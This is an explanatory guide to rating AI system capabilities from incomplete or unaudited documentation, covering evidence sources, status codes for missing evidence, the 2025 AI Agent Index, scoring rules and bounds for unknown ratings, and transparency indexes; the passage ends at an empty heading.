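# Rating AI system capabilities when documentation is incomplete or unaudited

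## What a capability rating is and what evidence it rests on

A capability rating is a score or level that an evaluator gives to one thing an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or repairing faulty code. Companies, governments and researchers use these ratings to compare systems, but they rarely have equally good evidence about every system. For example, a city's purchasing office might want an AI system that checks suppliers' invoices against the signed contracts and picks out overcharges. An employee might draw up a table of the three shortlisted products.

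| System | Finds overcharges | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 81% | An outside laboratory planted 200 overcharges; Alder found 162 |
| Birch | 90% | The developer's own document, reporting the developer's own test |
| Cedar | (blank) | No public information |

The table does not support the obvious ranking of Birch first and Cedar last. Birch's developer may have used easier invoices than the laboratory did. The employee knows how Alder did on one test and what Birch's developer claims, but knows nothing about Cedar, which could be the best of the three or the worst. Most mistakes in rating from incomplete documents come from confusing what a system can do with what the available evidence shows.

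### What the rating applies to

A capability is something that a given version of an AI system can do under stated conditions, such as the tools it may use, the prompt it receives and its computing budget. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers observe only performance, so they have to infer from a score of 162 out of 200 that Alder can find overcharges. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators usually skip this inference and treat the score as a measurement of capability without specifying what "capability" means for that test. The city might need a system that catches most overcharges on a single pass, or one that catches nearly all of them if a clerk runs it five times. Alder could meet one of these standards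 and fail the other on the same test runs.

The phrase "a given version" also matters because one brand name can cover many different things. Most products combine a model, the trained network that produces the output, with a scaffold, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as additional software built around an AI system to help it perform a task. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public results for SWE-bench, a test in which systems repair real faults in software projects. When the same model appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between its best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. When the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed, the median gap was 12.0 points. These figures do not establish that scaffolds matter more than models, because the data are observational and teams differ in effort and tune the two parts together.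 Still, 15.6 points is almost three times the typical spread between repeat entries of the same pair (5.4 points). Results can vary widely even under a label that names both parts. One pair of model and scaffold, entered three times at different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

How much the scaffold affects a comparison depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. The reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where systems reproduce the results of published research, and only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The lower estimate is very imprecise (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577), so it is better evidence that rankings can change than of how much they do. The paper recommends trying several scaffolds to rate the model. To rate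 the deployed system, which is nearly always what a buyer wants, it recommends treating the scaffold as part of what is measured.

The description should also include the computing budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term inference-time scaling for improving a system's capabilities by giving it more computing resources while it works on a problem. A system version is therefore a particular release of a model together with the scaffold, tools and settings it runs with. Without those details, readers can't tell exactly what a rating applies to. If the laboratory tested Alder with a spreadsheet tool that the city's licence leaves out, the 81 percent applies to a different product from the one the city is buying.

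### Who rates, and from what

Indexes such as the 2025 AI Agent Index compile comparable facts about many systems, mostly from public documents. Testing bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and government institutes in the United States and Britain run their own tests. Buyers do some of both, usually with less time and access.

The documents come mainly from developers. A model card is a short description that a developer publishes with a model, giving its intended uses, its limits and some test results. A system card is usually longer and covers the whole product, including its safeguards and the developer's tests for dangerous abilities. Technical reports explain how the developer built the model and tend to include a table of benchmark scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as "standardized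 tests" for AI. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark. Teams often submit their own entries, so a leaderboard can look like outside evidence when it isn't. The rater has to find out who ran the test, wherever the score appears.

That question separates first-party evidence, which the developer produced, from third-party evidence, which someone independent produced. *FLARE-AI* (2026) instead describes a spectrum, with contracted evaluators in the middle as second parties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the same division and cites third parties' lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers as one advantage of their work. By that standard, the laboratory that tested Alder is a third party if the city hired it and a second party if Alder's developer did. A rater with only two labels should at least note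 who paid for the evaluation and who could have stopped its publication.

Evidence labelled "third-party" can come from a developer's competitors. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) classified 248 sources that appeared after a model's release and found that 211 were wholly third-party and 17 wholly first-party. The other 20 came from developers that reported results for both their own models and other companies' models. The study labelled the results for their own models first-party and the rest third-party. This rule is consistent and probably the only workable one for a large survey. But a competitor has its own reasons to want a low score, so "third-party" means only that the model's developer did not produce the evidence, and whoever did may still have an interest in the result.

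Third-party evidence also depends on the developer more than its name implies. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators get only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside. Black-box access is probably enough for counting overcharges. A more serious problem for a rater is that companies often update their systems without letting outsiders reassess them, so independent results apply to versions that customers no longer use. The same paper found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them or describing their methods, so readers learn little more than that a test took place.

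Evaluators' access may be improving. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. The paper adds that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the independence of this work, and that the practice as a whole still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

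### Four ways to check a claim

People say that someone has "verified" a capability when they mean quite different activities. Birch's 90 percent is a convenient example.

The easiest check is to read the document. The employee opens Birch's system card and confirms that it reports 90 percent on a test of invoices for the version on sale. This catches copying errors and marketing that goes beyond the developer's own results, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Much of what index makers do is this kind of checking, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for testing.

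Re-running the test is a stronger check. An outsider runs the same version of Birch on the developer's invoices, with the same settings, and sees whether it scores close to 90 percent. If it does, that rules out an invented score and most scoring mistakes. But the re-run has the same weaknesses as the original test. If every invoice was clean and typed, neither score shows how well Birch reads crumpled scans.

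An evaluator can instead run a new test of the same capability, for example on last year's invoices from the city's own files. This is often the most valuable check for the buyer, but also the easiest to misread. If Birch scores 70 percent on the new test, the developer's figure could still be accurate, because it came from a different test. Only a re-run of the original test can show that the developer's figure was wrong.

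Auditing an organisation is different from rating a system's capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an auditor who assesses a company's safety and security practices, and states that auditing in its full sense does not yet exist. It gives METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as an early example of the first level on its own scale. An audit of Birch's developer might find careful staff and honest records, which would be a reason to trust the developer's figures more, but it would not produce a score for Birch on invoices. Buyers will probably see the two confused more often, because states are beginning to recognise auditors in law. California passed two such bills in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they make California the third state, with Connecticut and Virginia, to have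 a state-recognised framework for AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations.

### Three problem cases and one finding

A capability is undocumented, as Cedar's is, when no developer's document mentions it and no one has published a test of it. The correct entry is then "unknown", which means the evaluator doesn't have enough evidence to determine whether the system has the capability or how strong it is.

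A capability may be documented but not independently tested, like Birch's, which only its developer has tested. The entry for such a capability is "unverified". Some unverified claims come with a method and a number, and others are a single sentence on a product page, but in both cases the developer is the only source.

A capability may also be "in development", meaning that the developer has announced it, offers it only as a preview or runs it only internally. If Cedar's developer promises invoice checking in next spring's release, that promise is no evidence about the version the city can buy now. The labels can overlap, because "in development" describes the version, while "unknown" and "unverified" describe the evidence. For example, when a developer publishes its own scores for an unreleased model, it makes an unverified claim about a version in development.

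Suppose the laboratory gives Cedar the same 200 planted overcharges, the tools it needs and a sensible prompt, and Cedar finds none. The employee can then record that the capability is absent under those conditions, as firmly as Alder's 81 percent. The record has to include the conditions because a system may manage a task only when the user asks in the right way. This is one reason the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls it particularly challenging to make sure that a capability is absent. A blank cell, unlike a tested failure, means the city should write to the developer or arrange a test. If the employee enters a zero for both, later readers of the table can't tell them apart.

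### Silence in a disclosure index

Some well-known indexes rightly give a zero when a developer publishes nothing, because they rate disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), for instance, awards a point when a developer has rigorously evaluated its model's capabilities and reported the results by the time of release. Publishing nothing is therefore direct evidence about what the index measures.

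In a capability index, the same lack of disclosure is missing data. Disclosure and capability indexes can even rank the shortlist in opposite orders. If Alder's developer published no evaluations, Alder gets no credit for disclosure, although it is the only one of the three with an independent result. Birch gets credit for publishing, and would deserve the same credit if its card had reported 9 percent instead of 90. Anyone who uses a disclosure score as a proxy for capability will mark down secretive developers as incapable, which may be badly wrong.

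### What developers must now document

Legal duties to document have grown, but they make little information public. In the European Union, the main rule is *Article 53* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission as amended to July 2026. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Providers must also give companies that intend to build the model into their own systems enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. Models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, meaning a risk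 of large-scale harm.

The required detail also varies. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation and requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results only for systemic-risk models. If a European developer publishes nothing about a capability, that is weak evidence that no evaluation exists, because the results may be in a file that only regulators can request.

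The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Older models may comply later, since Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gave 2027 as the deadline for models already on the market when the duties first applied in August 2025.

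California's law requires more public disclosure, but about a narrower subject. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when they deploy a new model, they must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A system card or model card can serve as the report.

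Nothing on that list would require Birch's developer to publish a score for invoices, or Cedar's to mention invoices at all. The Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements is similarly narrow, since it covers catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Its practical reach is also unsettled. A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, treats the level of detail required in those frameworks as still open for California to decide. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow. This helps a rater directly, because where developers comply, a reader can tell a withheld result from one that may never have existed.

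## Recording unknown, unverified and absent as different findings

Before anyone scores a system, each cell of the comparison table needs a status code, a short label for what the search for evidence found. This code is separate from a score such as Alder's 81 percent, which measures how well Alder did. Cedar's code, "unknown," records how little the city's employee has found out about it.

### Three codes in the 2025 AI Agent Index

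The 2025 AI Agent Index applies this kind of coding on a large scale. *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement, as they stood on 31 December 2025. The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 cells, on matters such as the underlying model, the tools the agent can use, how a user can stop it and who has tested it. The annotators used only public information. They opened accounts where they could to look at the interfaces, but ran no experiments.

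The annotators had three codes for a cell with nothing to report. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means confirmed absence, and "Not applicable" means the field is irrelevant to the agent. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "Not applicable" under parent company. Public documents can confirm an absence when the developer states it. The entry for Claude Code includes Anthropic's statement that it doesn't publish fixed ranges of network addresses that websites could use to recognise its bots. Without that statement, the annotators could only have written that they found no addresses.

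The annotators also had two working markers, "UNSURE" for information that might exist somewhere and "TODO" for cells to revisit. Both are worth copying, because without them an annotator who runs out of time will probably write "None found", and nobody will be able to tell that entry from the result of a thorough search.

The index has no matching code for the cells that do have content, so a reader can't see at a glance whether anyone independent has checked them. The benchmark field includes only figures reported by developers, and only nine of the 30 agents have any. A rater who used those figures would have to code them as unverified until an independent result was available. Some cells are harder to classify. HubSpot, a business software company, reports that an outside firm tested its Breeze agents for security weaknesses but publishes neither the method nor the results, so the cell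 has content but no finding.

Whether a cell is empty also depends on what the annotators accept as evidence. In this index, a test of the underlying model alone doesn't count as a test of the agent. The annotators found no safety evaluations, third-party tests or benchmark results specific to Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. That entry would still be correct if the developers of Comet's underlying models had published dozens of tests. A rater with a looser rule could fill some of the same cells, so the rule has to appear next to the codes.

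### How the team checked its entries

Seven authors each annotated certain fields across all 30 agents, which kept the standard for each field consistent. A second annotator then reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 cells, or 2.7 percent, and resolved them through discussion. This rate is low, but it probably makes the annotations look more reliable than they are. Agreeing with an existing entry is easier than arriving at the same one from scratch, and two people who search the same websites will miss the same documents.

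The team also used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to search the web for primary sources on each cell and draft its own entry with a confidence rating. An annotator compared the two entries and checked the sources by hand. The prompt included the options "None found", "Not applicable" and "UNSURE", but not "None". The check was therefore better suited to finding documents the annotators had missed than to catching absences they had wrongly confirmed.

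Finally, the team sent each company a link to the draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Only 23 percent responded, and the team received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop from the previous edition's response rate to that edition's inclusion of academic groups, which answered more often. The timing can't have helped, since the window ran across the year-end holidays. A company that doesn't reply hasn't confirmed that its entry is correct, so most of the "None found" cells rest on the annotators' search alone.

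### Two counts of the empty cells

The current count of empty cells in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is 227, or 16.8 percent of all cells. This figure appears in the paper's May 2026 revision, in the conference version and on the AI Agent Index website. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a news page of 20 February 2026, gives 198, which comes from the first version of the paper, released that month.

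Both versions describe the agents as of 31 December 2025, so the differences reflect changes in the record rather than in the products. The share of safety fields without information fell from 64 to 60 percent for browser agents but rose from 63 to 66 percent for agents that automate business tasks. The number of agents with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight. A "none found" cell is always provisional, so a count of such cells needs a version and a date.

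Even the 227 may not all be "None found". The conference paper's chart of all 1,350 cells uses the same grey for "None" and "None found", so readers need the full annotations, which the team has also published, to tell confirmed absences from unsuccessful searches.

One heading in the findings contains a more serious slip, the claim that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. The evidence below it is that 21 of the 30 agents have no documented default behaviour on this point. The annotators didn't test how agents identify themselves, so the finding for those 21 should be "none found". Some of them may well disclose that they are AI without any document mentioning it. The Cambridge page repeats the stronger claim and gives its basis only in a footnote. The team is more careful about Chinese developers. Most have no documented safety framework, but the website adds that this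 may reflect how those companies document their work.

### What "not reported" can hide

"None found" tells a reader nothing about why there was nothing to find. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, consider the possible reasons. Both work at the Unique Identification Authority of India. In August 2026 they compared Indian models with leading foreign ones in eight domains, using only published scores. Where they found no score they wrote "not reported", which they say could mean any of four things:

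- The developer never ran the test.
- The developer ran it and didn't disclose the result.
- The developer left it out for strategic reasons.
- The test didn't apply to the model.

These reasons overlap, since a company may withhold a result strategically, but they have very different implications for capability. Agarwal and Jain don't try to separate the reasons because the public record doesn't allow it.

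A missing score can badly mislead a rater who treats it as a zero. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sarvam-105B from the Indian company Sarvam AI scores 90.6, while the four frontier models in the comparison have no scores. Entering zeros for them would put Sarvam-105B far ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The frontier models' developers have probably moved on to harder tests because the best models all score near the top of MMLU. On one of these harder tests, MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 5 scores 91.6 and Sarvam-105B scores 81.7. The coding results have similar gaps. Claude Opus 5 has the best score in the comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, at 79.2 percent, but it is missing from three other coding benchmarks because Anthropic publishes no scores on them.

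A rater can work around those gaps because other results exist for the same models, but can't do so for most of the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports to build foundation models. Agarwal and Jain found no standardised benchmark results for eight of them. A ninth, Gnani AI, reports 37.99 percent on a test of function calling, in which a model issues commands to other software, but that test falls outside the eight domains. The evidence for BharatGen and Avataar AI is limited, and only Sarvam AI reports results across several domains. According to the paper's text, ten organisations have no scores in the eight domains. That count apparently includes Avataar AI, although the paper's table lists limited evidence for the company, so "limited" and "none found" both need definitions.

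Agarwal and Jain are right not to treat the missing results as missing capability. Some of these organisations haven't publicly released a model, so there may be nothing to rate yet. Others may have working models and unpublished results. If a funding body made publishing certain scores a condition of support, as the paper proposes, most of the blanks would have an explanation.

The paper also shows why "not applicable" is safe only when a cell refers to one particular system. Avataar AI's model Varya generates video, but the benchmarks in the video domain test whether a model understands video, so Agarwal and Jain entered "not applicable" instead of a zero. That is correct for Varya, but the column is headed as the best Indian result, and it is reasonable to ask whether any Indian model understands video. For images, where they also found no Indian score, the same column reads "not reported",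 and the video cells should probably read the same way.

### Other code sets

Some rating scales include a separate mark for unknown. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) proposes a way to review research and teaching materials made with the help of AI. The reviewer gives the material a score from 0 to 4, or the letter U, on each of seven dimensions, such as whether someone can trace its sources. A 0 means the reviewer has established that the required practice is absent, while a U means the evidence is unavailable. A U can become a high or low score once the evidence is available.

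The scheme also specifies how a U affects the overall decision. Four of the seven dimensions are critical, and the material passes only if the lowest of their scores is at least 3:

min(m₁, m₂, m₄, m₅) ≥ 3

Scores of 4, 3, 3 and 3 meet the condition. Scores of 4, 2, U and 3 fail it whatever the U turns out to be, because the 2 is too low. Scores of 4, 3, U and 3 include no known failure, but the U leaves the outcome "not established". The city could use this rule for its essential requirements. A product that fails one is out, and the employee can stop searching for evidence on the others. A product with an unknown and no failures stays on the shortlist until someone tests it.

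Two features of the scheme would cause trouble in a capability table. First, a score of 1 covers arrangements that someone has "merely asserted", so weak evidence lowers the score itself. Birch would get a low mark for an untested claim that may be true. Second, zero has two meanings. On a separate scale for what a person has learned, zero means that the record contains no demonstration by that person, so their actual ability is unknown. Shintani defines both zeros clearly, but anyone who copied the numbers into a spreadsheet without the definitions would misread one of them.

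The Evaluation and Report Language (EARL), a World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary for recording test results, has five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. "Untested" means that nobody has carried out the test, and "cannot tell" means that it is unclear whether the subject passed. A capability rater would code both as unknown, but an untested capability needs a test and an inconclusive result needs a better one. A short reason is therefore worth adding after the code, such as "unknown (none found)" or "unknown (inconclusive)".

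Evidence can also be present but incomplete. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. Its protocol records the source search, the missing evidence, the legal and policy documents included and the cutoff date. Public sources rarely give a complete inventory of companies' computing clusters, so the paper's background comparison of national resources lists the facilities the team could document and doesn't present them as national totals. It also doesn't combine estimates of the AI workforce into one ranking, because sources define AI occupations differently.

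A developer may publish results for only three of the 20 languages its product supports, or two developers may define "overcharge" differently. The best remedy is usually to narrow the capability described in the table cell until it matches the evidence. If Birch's developer tested only typed invoices in English, "finds overcharges on typed English invoices" is unverified, and "finds overcharges on scanned invoices" belongs in a separate cell marked unknown.

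### From a search to one code

The following six questions combine these lessons. The employee answers them after finishing the search for evidence about one capability in one version of a system. If that version is still in development, the employee notes this next to its name.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the capability make sense for this system? | Go to 2 | Not applicable |
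| 2 | Did the search find any evidence about it in this version? | Go to 3 | Unknown (none found) |
| 3 | Has anyone independent of the developer tested it? | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4 | Do the independent results settle whether the system has it? | Absent if the system lacks it, otherwise independently tested | Unknown (inconclusive) |
| 5 | Does the developer claim that the system has it? | Unverified | Go to 6 |
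| 6 | Does the developer credibly state that the system lacks it? | Absent | Unknown (unclear) |

Alder reaches question 4 and is recorded as independently tested. Birch stops at question 5 as unverified, and Cedar stops at question 2 as unknown. If Cedar's only test had been on last year's version, Cedar would still stop at question 2, and the employee would mention the old result in a note.

The answer to question 1 should be "no" only when there is a positive reason for it, as with Varya. A developer's failure to mention invoices isn't such a reason, because the product may still be able to check them. Question 4 also needs care, because one poor run doesn't prove that a capability is absent.

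The answer to question 6 depends on the developer's interests. If Cedar's developer states that Cedar cannot compare invoices with contracts, it is giving up a possible sale, and the city can reasonably believe the statement. But a developer has a strong reason to deny that its model could help someone build a weapon, whether or not the denial is true, so that capability should stay unknown without outside evidence. When a capability is coded as absent on the developer's word, the record should name the developer as the source, since nobody else has confirmed the absence.

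### What to log before writing "none found"

A finding of "none found" is only as reliable as the record of the search behind it. That record should give the exact version and wording of the capability, then list the places searched. The annotators of the AI Agent Index used official documentation, company blogs, help pages, recorded demonstrations and trust centres, which are pages where companies post security documents. Those are mostly developers' own materials, so a capability rater should also search public leaderboards and independent testers' websites. Otherwise, the search will miss the evidence that could change a finding from "unverified" to "independently tested".

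The record must also include what the search left out. Staufer and colleagues relied on documents in English and Mandarin, although their index includes companies from Germany and Norway, and they warn that they may have missed information in other languages. For agents with public source code, the annotators read the documentation but didn't analyse the code. Those limits were sensible for a project with 1,350 cells, but readers need to know about them because a missing answer may be in the code.

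Finally, the record needs the date of the search, archived copies of the main pages, the name of a second person who looked, and the date on which someone asked the developer. The entry for Cedar might read as follows:

> This entry concerns whether Cedar 3.1 can find overcharges by comparing invoices with contracts. The first search, on 9 and 10 November 2026, covered the product documentation, help pages, company blog, trust centre, two leaderboards and the general web, in English only. No test was run. A colleague did a second search on 12 November. A question was sent to the developer the same day, with a reminder on 26 November. The developer had not replied by 4 December.

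A search like this takes about an afternoon of work and a few weeks of waiting for replies. There is no accepted minimum, and an evaluator should search more thoroughly when a wrong entry would do more harm. The city is also more likely to get a reply than the makers of an index are, because companies have more reason to answer a likely customer than to answer researchers. The cell should stay marked "to do" until somebody has asked the developer and given it time to reply.

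## Scoring a capability that the documentation does not mention

The code "unknown" is enough for a single cell, but evaluators often want one total for each system, and "unknown" can't be added to numeric scores. They have to replace each unknown with a number, leave it out, or give a range instead of a total. Their choice can determine which system ranks highest.

### Five rules and one example

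Suppose an evaluator compares two systems on ten equally important capabilities and rates each from 0 to 1. System A has six ratings, with a mean of 0.8. System B has nine, with a mean of 0.6. The other ratings, four for A and one for B, are unknown.

In the formulas below, *p* is the system's coverage (the share of applicable capabilities that have a rating), *m* is the mean of those ratings, and *c* is the average rating of comparable systems on the missing capabilities. For A, *p* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.8. For B, *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.6. In this example, *c* = 0.5.

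| Rule for missing ratings | Formula | System A | System B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | pm | 0.48 | 0.54 | B |
| Leave them out of the average | m | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Fill in the peer average | pm + (1 − p)c | 0.68 | 0.59 | A |
| Assume the maximum | pm + (1 − p) | 0.88 | 0.64 | A |
| Report bounds | pm to pm + (1 − p) | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.64 | Undecided |

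The totals for both systems differ between rows only because the unknowns are scored differently. A's six ratings add up to 4.8. An evaluator who counts the four unknowns as zero divides this by ten and gets 0.48, while one who leaves them out divides by six and gets 0.80. Using the peer average of 0.5 for each unknown raises the sum to 6.8, which gives a total of 0.68.

Leaving the unknowns out is still a guess, because it gives the same score as filling each gap with the system's own mean. A gets 0.80, as it would if its four unknown capabilities averaged 0.8, while each of B's unknowns is in effect rated at only 0.6. All four rules that produce a single number have the form pm + (1 − p)c, where p is the share of capabilities with known ratings and m is the mean of those ratings, and they differ only in c, the value given to each unknown.

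The evaluator can then find the assumption that the ranking depends on. If c is the same for both systems, A's total is 0.48 + 0.4c and B's is 0.54 + 0.1c, which are equal at c = 0.2. Anyone who expects the unknown capabilities to average more than 0.2 should rank A first, and anyone who expects less should rank B first. Publishing this threshold is more useful than publishing either ranking alone, because readers can then debate a specific assumption.

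The peer average is often the most sensible single guess for a missing score. But developers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, so the peers with a score on a capability are probably better at it than the peers without one. An evaluator can improve on the peer average by predicting the missing score from the system's other results. Both kinds of estimate need a label, because they look like measurements once they are in a spreadsheet.

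### What the bounds can settle

The bounds come from the economist Charles Manski's work on missing data. For problems such as a survey that some people don't answer, Manski asked what can be concluded from the data without assuming anything about the missing answers. For ratings between 0 and 1, the lowest possible total counts every missing rating as 0, and the highest counts every one as 1. The bounds are always 1 − p apart, so A's range is 0.4 wide and B's is 0.1 wide. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range, but fewer people would have reason to believe it. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

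The two ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which system is better overall. The buyer may still be able to choose between them. If the buyer needs a total of at least 0.5, B qualifies whatever its missing rating is, while A might not. If the buyer needs 0.7, B can't reach it, and only A is worth testing further.

The evaluator can also use the bounds to decide how much testing is enough. A wins if its four unknown capabilities average more than 0.40, even if B's one unknown capability scores 1. B wins if A's four average less than 0.15, even if B's unknown capability scores 0. Testing A's unknown capabilities one at a time narrows A's range by 0.1 with each result. If the first two score 0.8 each, A's lower bound rises to 0.64, which equals B's upper bound, so B can at best tie.

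These bounds account only for the missing ratings and treat every rating already in the table as exact. If one of A's six ratings came from its developer's own easy test, the true total could lie outside the range. The formula also assumes that all capabilities matter equally. If they don't, p has to be the rated capabilities' share of the total weight. For example, if A's four unrated capabilities carried half the weight, its range would be 0.5 wide.

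### How each rule treats a developer that withholds results

Suppose that three of System B's nine ratings are 0.2, and that its developer is the only source for them. If the developer withholds those three, the remaining six average 0.8, and B's record becomes identical to A's. The system is the same as before, but its total changes under every rule:

| Rule | B with nine published ratings | B after withholding the worst three |
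|---|---|---|
| Count missing as zero | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Leave missing out | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Fill in the peer average (0.5) | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Assume the maximum | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Report bounds | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.48 to 0.88 |

Leaving the unknowns out is therefore a poor rule for a public ranking whose results come from the companies being ranked, because a developer can raise its total by publishing less. Filling in the peer average lets a developer do the same by withholding any rating below 0.5. Of the four single-number rules, only counting missing ratings as zero penalizes B's developer for withholding. With bounds, withholding widens the range in both directions, so a reader can at least see that there is less evidence.

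The maximum rule looks absurd in this table because a high rating makes B look better. If the ten capabilities were dangerous, a rating of 0.88 would mean a more dangerous system, and B's developer would have a strong reason to publish.

### Three positions on missing evidence

People who argue about these rules often have different purposes in mind, and each position is convincing for the purpose it fits.

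"No evidence, no credit" is a suitable rule when a wrong guess would hurt the buyer and the developer could supply the evidence cheaply. The city from the earlier example can refuse to buy Cedar until somebody has tested it on invoices. It doesn't have to believe that Cedar would fail. If enough customers do the same, Cedar's developer has a commercial reason to run the test. The employee should still record the capability as unknown, not as zero. The rule disadvantages small developers, who may have good products but little money for testing.

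Researchers should score a capability that the documentation does not mention as unknown, not zero. Otherwise, the leading models without a published MMLU score would rank below Sarvam-105B. But a score of "unknown" doesn't help the city decide whether to buy, and a developer may be happy to leave its system's weak points undocumented. Putting bounds on the score helps with the buying decision, and running a new test solves both problems.

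When documentation doesn't mention a dangerous capability, it can be right to assume the model has it even if it probably doesn't. Wrongly assuming that a model can't help someone build a weapon could do far more harm than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. But evaluators need some reason to think the capability is possible, such as the model's size or its results on related tasks, because otherwise they would have to rank a small translation model with no documentation among the most dangerous systems in the world.

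Useful and dangerous capabilities should have separate totals. A cautious evaluator would enter 0 for an undocumented useful capability and 1 for an undocumented dangerous one, and the average of those two numbers has no sensible meaning.

### Why zero works in a transparency index

The count-as-zero rule works in a disclosure index because the index measures whether companies publish information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. On each of 100 indicators, a company gets one point if its disclosure meets a written standard and zero if it doesn't. The average total was 40.69. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14.

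These totals would be badly wrong as a measure of ability. Wan and colleagues included xAI because of its position at the technical frontier, and it tied for last place. Scores on the four indicators that concern capabilities are no better a guide. AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6 scores 75 percent on them, while Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 score 25 percent each. The four indicators cover whether the company lists the capabilities it trained for, publishes evaluations at release, provides the code and prompts to repeat them, and reports how far the training data overlap with the tests. None of them measures how well the model performed. All 13 companies score zero on the overlap indicator, which doesn't show whether the overlap is large or small.

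Even as findings about disclosure, the zeros depend on how thoroughly the team looked. Six of the companies didn't submit a report, so the team searched for their disclosures both manually and with an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found information that the manual search had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that the manual search had found on eight. The team then sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the average total rose by 9.71 points after the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures.

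Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team wrote, partly because a company can use its report to disclose things it has never published. But these companies may also be more open in general. On six indicators where the evidence has to be public, such as open weights and terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

These details affect how to read the headline result, a fall from an average of 58 in 2024. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, making several of them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, whereas the new rules require a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for. The companies were different too, and the share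 of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to the index's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, mentions the change in criteria but still presents the fall as a decline in transparency.

Some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in the second, although they too faced new indicators. The clearest evidence is that companies stopped publishing some facts. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model.

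### When a company states that it does not do something

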